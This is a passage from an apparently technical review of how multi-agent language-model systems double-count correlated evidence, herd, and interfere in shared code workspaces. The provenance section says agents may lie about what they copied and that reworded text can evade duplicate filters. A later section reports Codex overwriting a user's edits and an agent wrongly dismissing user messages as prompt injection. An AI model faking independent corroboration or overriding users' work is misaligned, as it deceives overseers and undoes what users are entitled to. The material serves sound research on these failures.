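Enke and Zimmermann scored answers on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the answer of someone who takes every report at face value. The median score was 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the other group. A participant with a score of 0.68 would have answered about 9.2 in the example. When the payment for accuracy was tripled, the median was still 0.65. But in a simpler version of the task the median was 0, so people can correct for a shared source when the overlap is simple enough.

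The error persisted when people could trade. Enke and Zimmermann gave the same kinds of reports to traders in an experimental market, and prices were too high in rounds where double counting made people too optimistic and too low in rounds where it made them too pessimistic.

### A language model that reads one memo 32 times

Bara used more than 20,000 calls to a small language model to measure how much agents' reports overlap. Each call gave the model a short memo about a fictional company. The memo stated the revenue of one part of the business, a second part's revenue as a percentage of the first, and a third part's as growth over an earlier figure, so the model had to calculate the total. The total implied by these figures differed from the company's true revenue by a random error with a standard deviation of 50.

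A formula then combined the reports into an estimate and a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The naive version of the formula treated all reports as independent. With one report, its range contained the true revenue in 94.0% of 300 test cases. With 32 reports on the same memo, this coverage fell to 26.3%. The range shrank to about 30 on either side of the estimate because the formula counted the reports as 32 separate sources, but the estimate was still typically wrong by about 84.

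In tests with 16 reports, coverage was 40.0% when all of them came from one memo and 92.7% when each came from a different memo, so the number of reports was not the cause of the low coverage. When each report came from a different memo, a formula that tracked sources did no better than the naive one.

Allowing for the shared memo corrected most of the error, but coverage still fell as low as 85%. Bara traced the remaining gap to errors that the readings had in common because the same model produced them all. The reading errors in two reports on the same memo had a correlation of 0.72. The *ρ* in the effective sample size also includes the error in the memo itself, which brings it to about 0.81, so 32 reports on the same memo are worth about 1.2 independent reports. A formula that allowed for both the memo's error and the shared reading errors kept coverage between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided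 to test this formula after seeing the simpler one fail, though its settings came from a separate set of cases.

The experiment used one small model and one kind of document, so other agents' misreadings may resemble each other more or less than these did. Because the language model never saw another agent's report, the results show how badly a naive formula fails on such reports, but not whether a language model would make the same mistake if it combined them itself.

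### Why the reports don't reveal their source

An operator might hope to detect the overlap from the reports. Bara proves that no method can do this reliably, using a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Two reports answer yes, and each kind of report is right 70% of the time. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of yes is 0.70. If the two are independent, it is

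0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49/0.58 = 0.845

A method that uses only the reports has to give the same probability whether the two agents reported independently or one copied the other. The best compromise is about 0.772, which is off by about 0.072 in either case. An operator who knows how often agents copy one another can choose a probability that is right on average, but still can't tell which pairs are copies.

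Developers may try to remove duplicates by discarding reports with similar text. This can discard independent reports, since investigators who find the same thing may describe it in nearly the same words. It can also miss copied reports, since an agent can easily reword what it copies.

Bara tested such a filter on 200 sets of four reports. The filter converted each report's explanation into numbers that represent its meaning, grouped explanations with similar numbers, and counted each group once. The reports in a set came from either one memo or four, and a program wrote their explanations in either similar or different vocabulary without changing the estimates. Using different rather than similar vocabulary raised the average number of groups by 1.43, while going from one memo to four raised it by only 0.04.

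Making the definition of similarity stricter or looser would not have fixed the filter. At every setting, it either merged at least 84.6% of the pairs from different memos with similar wording, or separated at least 84.6% of the pairs from the same memo with different wording. Bara designed the texts to be misleading, so a filter may do better on ordinary reports. But anyone who wants to fake agreement can write similarly misleading texts. Bara cites work by Lee and Kim in which passages with varied wording created false corroboration and got past near-duplicate filters.

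### What provenance records add

Since the texts are not enough, the system has to record provenance, meaning where each piece of information came from and what an agent derived it from. A provenance record can be a diagram with arrows from documents to agents' summaries of them, and from those summaries to later reports. Following the arrows backwards from a report leads to its original sources.

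An operator who knows which source each report relies on can group the reports by source before counting them. By Bara's estimates, 16 reports are worth about 1.2 independent reports if they all describe one memo, 4.7 if they are split evenly among four memos, and 16 if each describes a different memo. Knowing the sources also helps the operator spot reports that add nothing, such as an exact copy of one they already have.

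But a complete and accurate-looking record leaves several things uncertain:

- Two reports with no recorded source in common may still share one. Their datasets may sample the same population, or their authors may both have relied on a conversation that nobody wrote down.
- The record shows that two reports overlap, but not by how much. That depends on how the agents read the source, and Bara had to measure it on cases with known answers.
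- A model's training data is also a source. An agent that was told only to paraphrase a report may correct it from what it learned in training, and ten copies of that agent will probably make the same correction. Bara invented the companies in the experiment so that the model could not already know their revenue.
- An accurate record can lead back to a false document.
- Agents may lie about their sources. If an operator gives more weight to independent reports, an agent has a reason to hide what it copied. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a seller whose agents bid and comment in an online auction so that a buyer thinks many separate people want the item.

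Honest agents may also want to keep their sources secret, as a journalist or a company might. Bara suggests that cryptography could let two agents prove that their recorded sources differ without naming those sources, but leaves the design of such a system to future work.

### When following others stops information from accumulating

Agents that decide one after another can end up with very little information even if they never double count. Abhijit Banerjee explained how in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, who called the result an informational cascade.

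Suppose agents decide in turn whether to adopt a piece of software, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent runs a private test that is right 70% of the time. It can see what earlier agents decided, but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own test.

1. The first agent's test is positive, so it adopts the software. The others can infer its result.
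2. The second agent's test is also positive, so it adopts too. With a negative result it would have had one test on each side and would have rejected the software, so the others can infer its result as well.
3. The third agent's test is negative. It now knows of two positive results and one negative, which make the software 70% likely to be good, so it adopts. It would also have adopted after a positive test, so its decision tells the others nothing.
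4. The fourth agent knows no more than the third did and also adopts whatever its test shows. So does every agent after it.

After a hundred adoptions, the probability that the software is good is still 0.845, as it was after two. About 15% of cascades in this example are therefore wrong, although a majority vote among a hundred test results would almost certainly be right. No agent has made a mistake, since the third agent would have been right only 30% of the time if it had followed its own test instead of the first two adoptions.

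Double counting makes agents overconfident. An observer who assumed that ten adoptions reflected ten positive tests would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1 in the software's favour, when the correct odds are about 5.4 to 1.

In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) describe cascades as a complete blockage of learning, and add that mass behaviour can be fragile. In the software example, a single published test result could break the cascade. If the third agent had revealed its negative result, a fourth agent with another negative result would have counted two positive and two negative results and rejected the software. Cascades form easily here because a yes-or-no decision reveals so little, whereas a trader who can set any price reveals more.

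Language models that talk to one another can also fail to use what one of them knows. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with discussions among three language-model agents about a logic puzzle in which players select cards. Everyone answered alone first. The agents followed the majority more often than people did, settled on an answer sooner, and were less likely to bring up a card that only one member had selected.

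When just one of the three agents started with the correct answer, the group's average final score was below that agent's starting score in 46–51% of runs. The same happened in 53–79% of human groups that started in the same position, although there were fewer than 100 such groups. So although the agents agreed faster, they did not lose a correct answer more often than people did.

### Song recommendations among 168,480 agents

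Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied much longer sequences of decisions in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted Music Lab, the experiment with hidden and visible download counts that Sinha and colleagues had used as a test case. The new version used the titles and lyrics of 48 songs that the researchers had generated with AI. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite music genres. It chose four titles, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend.

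For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 separate worlds, each with its own agents and recommendation counts:

- In one world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. Their choices measured how appealing each song was to that model.
- In eight worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received from earlier agents in that world. The songs appeared in random order.
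- In another eight worlds of 720 agents, the songs also appeared in order of popularity.

This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. To measure how far the counts shifted recommendations, the researchers calculated the divergence

Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is a song's share of recommendations in a world with counts and *q* is its share in the world without them. If two songs had equal shares without counts but 80% and 20% with them, the divergence would be 0.19.

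When the songs were in random order, the models' average divergence was about nine times as high as in the original human data. When the songs were in order of popularity, it was about four times as high. The eight models that did not reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models with songs in random order, and 3.2 times as far with songs in order of popularity. In the popularity condition, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as high.

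The early agents had a lasting effect. The table shows how closely songs' final popularity matched their appeal without counts when the songs were listed in order of popularity. It also shows how closely the choices of all later agents matched the songs' popularity among the first 30.

| Population | Correlation with appeal without counts | Correlation with the first 30 agents' choices |
|---|---|---|
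| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Average of eight other models | 0.34 | 0.93 |

In the Gemma 3 4B worlds, the last 690 agents reproduced the preferences of the first 30 almost perfectly. Anyone who treated the final counts as 720 separate opinions would have greatly overestimated how much evidence they provided about the songs.

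People's choices moved back towards the more appealing songs as the experiment went on. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the second half of the choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than the first half did. Among the language models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero when songs were in order of popularity. Some models had less room to improve because their choices already matched the songs' appeal well. The models' choices might also have corrected themselves over longer sequences.

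The comparison with people is rough. People listened to songs by real bands and chose which to download, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People decided how many songs to try, but agents had to try four. When songs were not ordered by popularity, people saw them in a grid and agents saw them in a list. Divergence fell when the researchers let agents preview 12 songs instead of four, so the size of the effect depends partly on the task. Hashemi and colleagues say researchers would need to repeat their version with people to rule out these differences as the explanation.

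Comparisons between the models are more reliable because they all did the same task. Models with higher scores on a general intelligence benchmark tended to diverge less, but the best models available in late 2026 are newer than any in the experiment. Each world contained only copies of a single model, so the results may not apply to mixed groups.

The experiment also does not show that individual agents misread the counts. There was no correct song to recommend, and an agent that has seen only titles may have good reason to preview what others liked. To test for a misreading, researchers could tell some agents that their predecessors had also seen the counts. An agent that understood that this made the predecessors' choices less independent would rely on the counts less.

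### Estimates that return to their sender

An agent can also receive its own estimate back as part of another agent's. Engineers have long dealt with this in networks of sensors and vehicles that exchange estimates, and they call the repeated use of common information "data incest" (Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, *Decentralized Data Fusion*).

Suppose agent A estimates demand at 100, with an error variance of 4. Agent B has no data of its own, so it adopts A's estimate and later sends it back. If A treats the two estimates as independent, it adds their precisions (1 divided by the variance) to get 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which gives an error variance of 2. Each time they repeat the exchange, the variance A calculates halves again. After ten rounds it is about 0.004, although the estimate is still 100 and its real error variance is still 4.

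A could discard the returned estimate if it recognised it. But according to Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, it quickly becomes impossible to track which sensor contributed what in a large network. Their article explains a cautious way to combine estimates without this knowledge. Covariance intersection replaces the sum of the precisions with a weighted average:

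1/*P* = *ω*/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*P*₂

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two estimates, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are their error variances, *P* is the variance of the combined estimate, and *ω* is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen to minimize *P*. The combined estimate is *P* × (*ωx*₁/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)*x*₂/*P*₂). In the example, the formula gives a precision of 1/4 for any weight, so A's variance stays at 4 however often B returns its estimate.

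If neither original estimate understates its own variance, the estimate from covariance intersection will not either, whatever the correlation between them. However, the method loses precision when the estimates are independent. If B had made its own observation with a variance of 4, the correct combined variance would be 2, but covariance intersection would still give 4. If the variances are 1 and 4, it keeps the estimate with variance 1 and discards the other.

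Covariance intersection is more useful when agents estimate several quantities and know different things about them. Suppose A's variance is 1 for demand in the north and 9 for demand in the south, while B's is 9 in the north and 1 in the south. Covariance intersection then gives a variance of 1.8 for each region. That is twice the 0.9 they could reach if their estimates were known to be independent, but well below the 9 that each agent has in one region on its own.

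Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no other method can guarantee a tighter bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. For three or more estimates, a better method may exist. Bara also cites an extension that uses partial knowledge of the overlap, which provenance records could supply.

Operators of language-model agents would first have to measure the agents' error variances on cases with known answers. The guarantee does not hold for an agent that is overconfident from the start.

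### Stored memories and retrieved web pages

An agent with long-term memory can mistake its own earlier estimate for new evidence. Suppose a supplier is equally likely to deliver on time or late, and an agent reads an email that makes late delivery 70% likely. The agent saves a note that the delivery will be late. The next day it finds both the email and the note, treats them as independent reports that are each right 70% of the time, and raises its estimate to 84.5%. With three such notes, it becomes 96.7% sure, although all its evidence comes from one email.

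Web searches can create a longer loop. The agent publishes a summary of the email, another agent writes an article based on it, and the first agent's next search returns that article. The article has a different author and different wording, so the first agent has little reason to suspect that it repeats its own conclusion. If the agent checks only its log of past actions, it will find the summary but not the article.

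Li and colleagues, in their paper on belief updates, warn that agents can store early errors as assumptions and mistake them for corroboration when they come up again. They add that developers will miss such loops if they test the underlying model without its memory and tools. Their argument is conceptual, and Bara did not test what happens when information from one source passes along a chain of agents, so neither paper measures how large the effect is in practice.

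An operator can check for a memory loop by withdrawing the original evidence. In the delivery example, the operator would tell the agent that the email was about another order. An agent that had counted the email once would return to 50%, but one that had treated its three notes as separate evidence would remain 92.7% sure. To correct itself, the second agent would need to know that all three notes came from the email, so an agent has to save the source with each conclusion.

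## Interpreting changes in a shared workspace

Coding agents that work in the same folder treat its files, test results and databases as information about the project. Another agent's work can change any of these, and the change usually shows less about where it came from than a written report does. An agent that overlooks its peers will attribute the change to something else. It may mistake a peer's new function for an established part of the project, or look for a bug in its own code when a peer's edit has made a test fail.

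An agent may also assume that the user wanted a change to a file, sometimes because it has been instructed to. Tech Dev Notes reproduces instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which forbid it to revert changes it did not make, "since these changes were made by the user". This assumption is sensible when one user and one agent share a folder. Once a second agent joins them, the rule leads the first agent to treat the second's mistakes as the user's changes.

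The error can also reinforce itself. Suppose agent A adds a discount column to a shared test database to try out an idea, then abandons the idea and forgets about the column. Agent B finds the column, concludes that the shop offers discounts, and writes code to calculate them. A later finds B's code and takes it as confirmation that the project needs discounts, although no user asked for them.

### A replaced test fixture

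In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded a case of one agent changing what another was testing. They ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, with and without the ability to start sub-agents, which work in parallel on parts of a task. In one run, Claude Code was rebuilding a command-line program called clog-cli, with one sub-agent handling Markdown and another JSON. Each needed a fixture, a set of prepared files to test on, and both happened to choose the folder /tmp/t1.

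1. The Markdown agent created its fixture in the folder.
2. The JSON agent deleted the folder and created its own fixture under the same name.
3. The Markdown agent carried on with the wrong fixture, unaware of the change.

From then on, anything the Markdown agent learned from the folder partly reflected the JSON agent's choices. If a test failed, the Markdown agent could easily blame its own code and change something that already worked. A passing test would have been no more reliable, because it would have run on the wrong files. In another run, a sub-agent replaced the computer's shared copy of Git, the program that tracks versions of files, so later tests in that run used the altered program.

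An ordinary write conflict does not depend on what an agent believes caused a change. In a Codex run, the main agent had written and built a program when a sub-agent replaced two of its files with a different design. The main agent noticed, reconciled the versions and passed the official test. The overwrite created extra work, but the main agent did not mistake the new files for something else. Git also reports a conflict when it can't combine two edits to the same lines, regardless of what either agent believes.

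Li and colleagues' annotators found 804 instances of coordination failure in 650 of the 1,062 runs with sub-agents enabled. Of those instances, 213 were concurrent writes and 54, including the clog-cli case, were contamination of a shared environment. The annotators classified what happened to the files, not what the agents believed, so 54 is only a rough guide to how often agents misread a peer's change.

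### How often agents' work overlaps

Overlapping work is common on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project, that agents submitted between December 2024 and July 2025. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request in the same project. In 99.5% of overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same product, though ten very active projects supplied most of the pairs.

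The researchers then took one pair from each of 747 projects and tried to merge the two sets of changes. They could test 716 of the pairs. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of pairs from the same product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. About 42% of the conflicts were over whole files, where either one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited, or both had created different versions of the same new file.

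In a follow-up analysis, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) compared the two kinds of pair in the 60 projects that had both. The conflict rate was 28.3% for pairs of the same product and 43.3% for pairs of different products, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.078). The earlier gap therefore does not show that products from different vendors work together badly, and the paper does not claim that they do.

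Comparing lists of edited files would have missed 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, because the two pull requests had no edited file in common. Such pairs can still conflict because a pull request's list shows how it differs from its own starting version, whereas Git compares both branches with their last common ancestor, which may be older. A trial merge typically takes about 0.02 seconds on a local copy, so an operator can test every pair.

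Conflicts with the main version of a project are also common. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merges for 107,026 agent pull requests and found that about 28% conflicted with the branch they targeted.

Git reports all these conflicts, so they are less likely to mislead an agent than changes that merge cleanly but don't work together. In an example from Xu and colleagues, one agent changes a function to require an extra input while another adds code that calls it the old way. Each change works alone, but the combination fails. The second agent may then search for a bug in code that was correct when it wrote it. The trial merges did not measure such failures.

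### What claims and announcements added

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) tests whether agents produce better code when they tell one another what they are doing. The agents share a folder in which software merges simultaneous edits character by character. The software keeps every edit, so if two agents insert conflicting versions of a function, both stay in the file and the program may not compile. The agents therefore also have tools to claim a file, announce progress and see who holds what. The system rejects a claim to a file that another agent already holds.

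In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents built a financial ledger. The pairs generally had about ten minutes. The single agent also had ten minutes, which gave it about half the computing time of a pair. The three-phase arrangement had twice as long, to match the pairs' total computing time.

| Arrangement | Average quality score (0 to 1) | Average functions working, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
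| Three phases in sequence, one agent at a time | 0.333 | 1.46 |
| Two agents in separate folders, files combined at the end | 0.456 | 1.00 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 3.67 |
| Two agents with the merging layer alone | 0.575 | 4.91 |
| The same, with instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 4.70 |
| The same, with tools for claims and announcements | 0.669 | 5.06 |

Sonnet 4.6 itself assigned the quality score by reading the code and rating how well it covered the requirements, how correct it looked, how well written it was, and how thorough its tests were. Two other models gave similar rankings on a subset of runs. Cho and Lee later ran the saved programs to check ten functions, such as creating an account and rejecting an unbalanced transaction.

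Cho and Lee attribute the gain to explicit coordination. Adding the tools raised the quality score by 0.081, whereas the instructions alone had raised it by 0.013. But each of these groups had only 7 to 14 scored runs, and the uncertainty interval for the 0.081 increase includes zero.

Judging by the working programs, though, most of the improvement came from the merging layer. Moving from separate folders to the merging layer raised the average from 1.00 working functions to 4.91, and adding the instructions and tools raised it only to 5.06. The separate folders did badly partly because of how the researchers combined them. If both agents had written a file with the same name, the later version silently replaced the earlier one. Git would have reported a conflict, so this is evidence against combining files without checking for conflicts, not against giving agents separate copies.

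The quality score fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four. The experiment did not measure what agents believed about one another's changes, so it does not show whether announcements corrected misreadings or only kept agents out of each other's files.

### Overriding a change that the user did make

An agent that distrusts unexplained changes may undo the user's work. In a forum post titled *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a user complained that Codex restored old versions of files they had changed while it was working. One complaint is little evidence of how often this happens.

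*Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses the SWE-Touch benchmark to study how agents respond to such edits. When an agent reached the relevant code in a bug-fixing task, a simulated user usually inserted an edit and sent a message defending it, up to three times. The edits were deliberately wrong, so overriding them was often the right response. Across nine models, the average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points.

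The researchers examined 526 failed runs on tasks that the same models had solved without the edits. Agents kept the wrong edit in 63.3% of these runs and replaced it with another mistake in 13.9%. Excessive deference was therefore the more common problem, but the benchmark can't measure how often agents discard correct edits. When the user instead made a small helpful edit, success rates changed by only 0.1 points on average, so outside edits were not disruptive in themselves.

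In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly dismissed the user's messages as a prompt injection, text that an attacker plants to manipulate an agent. It then wrote the correct fix but left the user's code in the file, so the program still failed. On another task, GPT 5.5 suspected that someone had edited the file and checked Git's record of changes before acting. It found that the user had made the edit, but knowing who made a change does not establish whether the change is right. GPT 5.5 decided to build on the edit and also failed.

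Announcing an edit did not reliably help either. Tan and colleagues compared silent edits with announced ones for four models. One model did better when the user announced the edit, and three did slightly worse. The announcements insisted that the edit was correct, so the comparison does not show how agents would respond to a neutral label.

### Choosing how agents share files

The simplest protection is to use one agent. Li and colleagues found that enabling sub-agents multiplied token use by 1.41 to 3.31. With sub-agents, Claude Code's success rate fell from 83% to 59% on short bug-fixing tasks but rose from 7.1% to 21.4% on the longest tasks. If several agents are worth using, the operator can combine four protections.

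| Protection | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated copies of files, fixtures and databases | Setting up each copy and merging the results | Each copy passes its tests, but the combined version fails |
| An authorship label on every change | Recording every write, and more for agents to read | Changes have no label, or several agents share one |
| Claims and announcements | Messages and waiting, which increase with the number of agents | Two agents hold the same file, or a claimed file stays unwritten while others need it |
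| Re-reading the current state before acting | Extra time and tokens | An agent's test results change although its code has not |

Isolation has to cover everything the agents write to. Separate Git branches would not have prevented the clog-cli error, because the fixture was in a temporary folder outside the project. OpenAI's *Prompting* advises users not to let two Codex sessions modify the same files. Each cloud session works on its own copy of the project in an isolated environment.

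An authorship label shows who changed a file, much as a provenance record shows where a report came from. Since nearly all overlapping pull requests come from the same product, a label that names only the product would rarely distinguish one agent from another. Labels should identify the individual agent and its task, and indicate whether the user asked for the change. Cho and Lee's archives lacked such labels, so even the researchers could not determine how often agents had edited files that other agents had claimed.

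File claims should allow exceptions. In one AgentRoom run, an agent fixed a one-line error in a peer's file that was blocking all the tests, then announced the fix. Across 65 runs, those with at least one write to an unclaimed file averaged a score of 0.67, compared with 0.58 for those without any. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an operator should not treat every unclaimed write as a failure.

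Making agents wait for one another slows their work considerably. Subramanian and colleagues simulated such delays using the history of 97 projects. Handling one pull request at a time removed all overlaps in edited files but increased the median completion time by 167%. Delaying only the pull requests that a model predicted would overlap removed 92% of overlaps and increased the median completion time by 65%. In the simulation, the delays did not change how agents behaved.

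Re-reading a file takes less work, and some products already prompt agents to do it. *Claude Code Gets Smarter About File Changes It Couldn't Show You* describes a notice that a user or an automatic code checker has changed a file, with an instruction to re-read it if the agent needs the current content. For a fixture, an agent can save a checksum, a short code calculated from the files' contents, and check it against the current files before each test. In the clog-cli case, this would have revealed that the fixture had been replaced, but not who had replaced it.

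If a test fails, the agent can rebuild the fixture in a private folder and rerun the same code. A pass suggests that the shared folder caused the failure, while a second failure makes a bug in the agent's own code more likely. The agent can also ask the user. One revision of the Codex instructions, *feat: clarify that gpt-5-codex should not amend commits unless requested*, tells the agent to stop immediately and ask when it notices unexpected changes. In a busy shared folder, that rule could constantly halt work. If reliable labels showed who made each change, the agent would need to ask only about changes that no known peer had made.

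## Designing agents that discount their own and their peers' influence

A label on a file can show which agent changed it, but an index or a price combines everyone's influence in one number. To detect what happened outside the system, an agent has to work out how much it and the other agents contributed to that number and subtract that amount.

### Correcting the five purchasing agents

The five purchasing agents read an index equal to 10 plus 0.8 times the average of their last estimates. They settle at 50 when they take the index at face value. Suppose each agent instead subtracts *k* times that average from the index and uses the result as its new estimate. The new estimate is then 10 + (0.8 − *k*) × the last average, and the agents settle at 10/(0.2 + *k*).

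| What each agent subtracts | *k* | Long-run estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 |
| Its own influence | 0.16 | 27.8 |
| Everyone's influence, underrated | 0.7 | 11.1 |
| Everyone's influence | 0.8 | 10 |
| Everyone's influence, overrated | 0.9 | 9.1 |

An agent that subtracts only its own influence still gets an estimate almost three times too high, even with a complete log that it uses correctly. Its four peers read the same index, reach the same estimate and together push the index up four times as much as it does. The more agents share the feedback, the less an agent's own log helps. If 100 agents together produced the feedback of 0.8 and each subtracted only its own hundredth, their estimates would settle at 48.1.

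Correcting roughly for every agent's influence works much better than correcting exactly for only one's own. It also helps when agents don't know about one of their peers. If a sixth identical agent joins unnoticed, naive estimates climb to 250, whereas the estimates of agents that subtract the influence of the five they know about settle at 11.9.

However, the agents must subtract the estimates that produced the reading. If they use estimates one round too old, they will still end at 10, but only after rising to 18 and falling to about 4. An agent therefore needs to know the delay as well as the feedback strength.

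Subtracting agents' influence can also remove real information. If one agent lowers its estimate because of something it heard privately, agents that subtract everyone's influence will get the same result as before. They should treat that agent's estimate as a separate report and count it once.

### Treating one's own actions as choices

An agent can also mistake its own past actions for evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this happens in sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a series. In the paper's example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

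The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. It then makes its own choice and picks box 1 at random. In its records, choosing box 1 has always led to the prize, so it assigns a probability of 1 to winning, when the true probability is one half. The expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because the location caused it, but the location had no effect on the model's choice.

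Bayes' rule shows what to change. Let *θ* be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* the result. Someone watching the expert should update in proportion to

P(*θ*) × P(*a* | *θ*) × P(*o* | *θ*, *a*)

When the agent chose *a* itself without knowing *θ*, it should leave out the middle term. Statisticians call this treating the action as an intervention. The agent then learns from the action's result but not from the action itself.

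Ortega and colleagues also tried a task with five slot machines, where the best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that has learned from this expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. It should lower its belief that machine 3 is the best from 20% to 7.7%. If it also counts its own choice as evidence, it instead raises that belief to 33%, and every further failure on machine 3 doubles the odds it assigns to that machine being the best. Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round runs of each method. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs when it counted its choices as evidence, but had moved to the best machine by the end of all three when it treated its choices as interventions.

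*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the same error in a language model that can't identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the model's input. In the training data, people who named an author usually knew the answer, so the model treats the name as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeats it with more confidence.

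Labelling the model's own words helps only if the model has learned to use the labels. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model acts, an expert then reveals what it would have done, and the model is corrected towards the expert's choice. This requires an expert who can respond to situations the model creates. They describe learning the same thing from old recordings as an open problem, because a recording can't continue once the model departs from it. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results also removes the error. The training data must include the results, since retraining on the model's own text alone would only confirm its guesses. The error is small to begin with when the model can observe enough to infer what the expert knew.

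### What a peer's action is evidence of

An agent should ignore its own actions as evidence, but it can't simply ignore its peers' actions, because a peer may know something. Suppose a peer chooses box 1. If the peer is the expert, the prize is certainly there. If the peer is another copy of the model choosing at random, the probability is still 50%. If the peer is equally likely to be either, the probability is 75%.

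In all three cases the agent keeps the middle term, P(*a* | *θ*), but must set its value according to how the peer chose. If the peer copied the agent, it would have chosen box 1 wherever the prize was, so the term cancels out. The remedy for an agent's own actions therefore extends to peers only when their choices add no new information. Ortega and colleagues don't address this distinction, because their model treats other players as part of the environment. Provenance records can help by showing what a peer had seen before it acted.

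An agent's own estimate can be good evidence about what its copies estimated, though not about outside demand. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of agents that use such similarities by predicting their own actions along with everything else they observe. A purchasing agent that knows its peers are copies could subtract 0.8 times its own last estimate instead of 0.8 times the average. If all five did so, they would reach 10 without seeing one another's logs.

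The shortcut fails if the peers behave differently from the agent. The agent settles at 20.5 if the other four are naive and at 6.1 if they keep their estimates at zero. A designer should therefore confirm that the peers behave like the agent before relying on the shortcut.

Using similarity between agents to choose actions is more controversial than using it to interpret a signal. In standard game theory, a rational player defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues' agents can instead cooperate with a copy of themselves, because each takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. By the same reasoning, two copies that sell competing products might keep their prices high.

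### Learning alongside peers that learn

Learning agents differ in how much they model their peers. Suppose ten delivery agents choose every day between a main road, which takes 30 minutes, and a shortcut, which takes 10 minutes plus 4 for each agent on it. On the first day, all ten choose the shortcut, and each trip takes 50 minutes.

An independent learner treats its peers as part of the environment and records only its own choices and results. It concludes that the shortcut takes 50 minutes, although that time reflected its peers' behaviour on one day rather than the road itself, and switches to the main road. The other nine do the same, so none of them learns that the shortcut, now empty, would take a single driver 14 minutes.

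A joint-action learner also observes what its peers did and learns the result of each combination of choices. It can discover that travel time depends on the number of drivers, but it still has to predict that number. If all ten agents predict it from the average of past days, they soon switch roads together almost every day. Each keeps forecasting about four peers on the shortcut, as an even split would produce, but the real number is always nine or none.

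Opponent modelling goes further by predicting how peers will choose, or even how they will learn. An agent that understood the pattern could take the shortcut on days when the others avoid it, but if all ten did this, they would all take the shortcut on those days. According to Meulemans and colleagues, methods that account for peers' learning often implicitly assume that the peers aren't doing the same. Their theory avoids this assumption, but its guarantees require each agent to start with a set of hypotheses that includes the true description of the whole system, including its peers, which is a theoretical ideal that nobody can build directly.

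Designers who control the rewards can instead use a difference reward, which is the group's result minus what it would have been if the agent had taken some default action. With five agents on the shortcut, both roads take 30 minutes and no driver would save time by switching. But a driver on the shortcut delays the four others there by 4 minutes each, so its difference reward is −16 if the default is the main road. With three on the shortcut, a driver there saves itself 8 minutes and delays the other two by 8 minutes in total, so its reward is zero. Agents that learn from these rewards will tend towards two or three drivers on the shortcut, which cuts the group's total travel time from 300 minutes to 276.

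The comparison holds everyone else's actions fixed, which can badly understate an agent's influence. When the index is at 50, removing one purchasing agent's estimate immediately lowers it by 8. The other four agents then respond to the lower reading, and the index ends at 27.8, a total fall of 22.2.

| Approach | What it must observe | How it fails when peers also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | Its own actions and rewards | Its records describe peers that have since changed |
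| Joint-action learner | Peers' actions as well | It predicts peers from their past, and copies make the same wrong prediction together |
| Opponent modelling | Enough of peers' behaviour to infer how they choose or learn | The peers may be modelling it in return |
| Difference reward | The group's result, and a way to calculate it without the agent's action | It leaves out how peers would have responded |

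### Stable and optimal predictions

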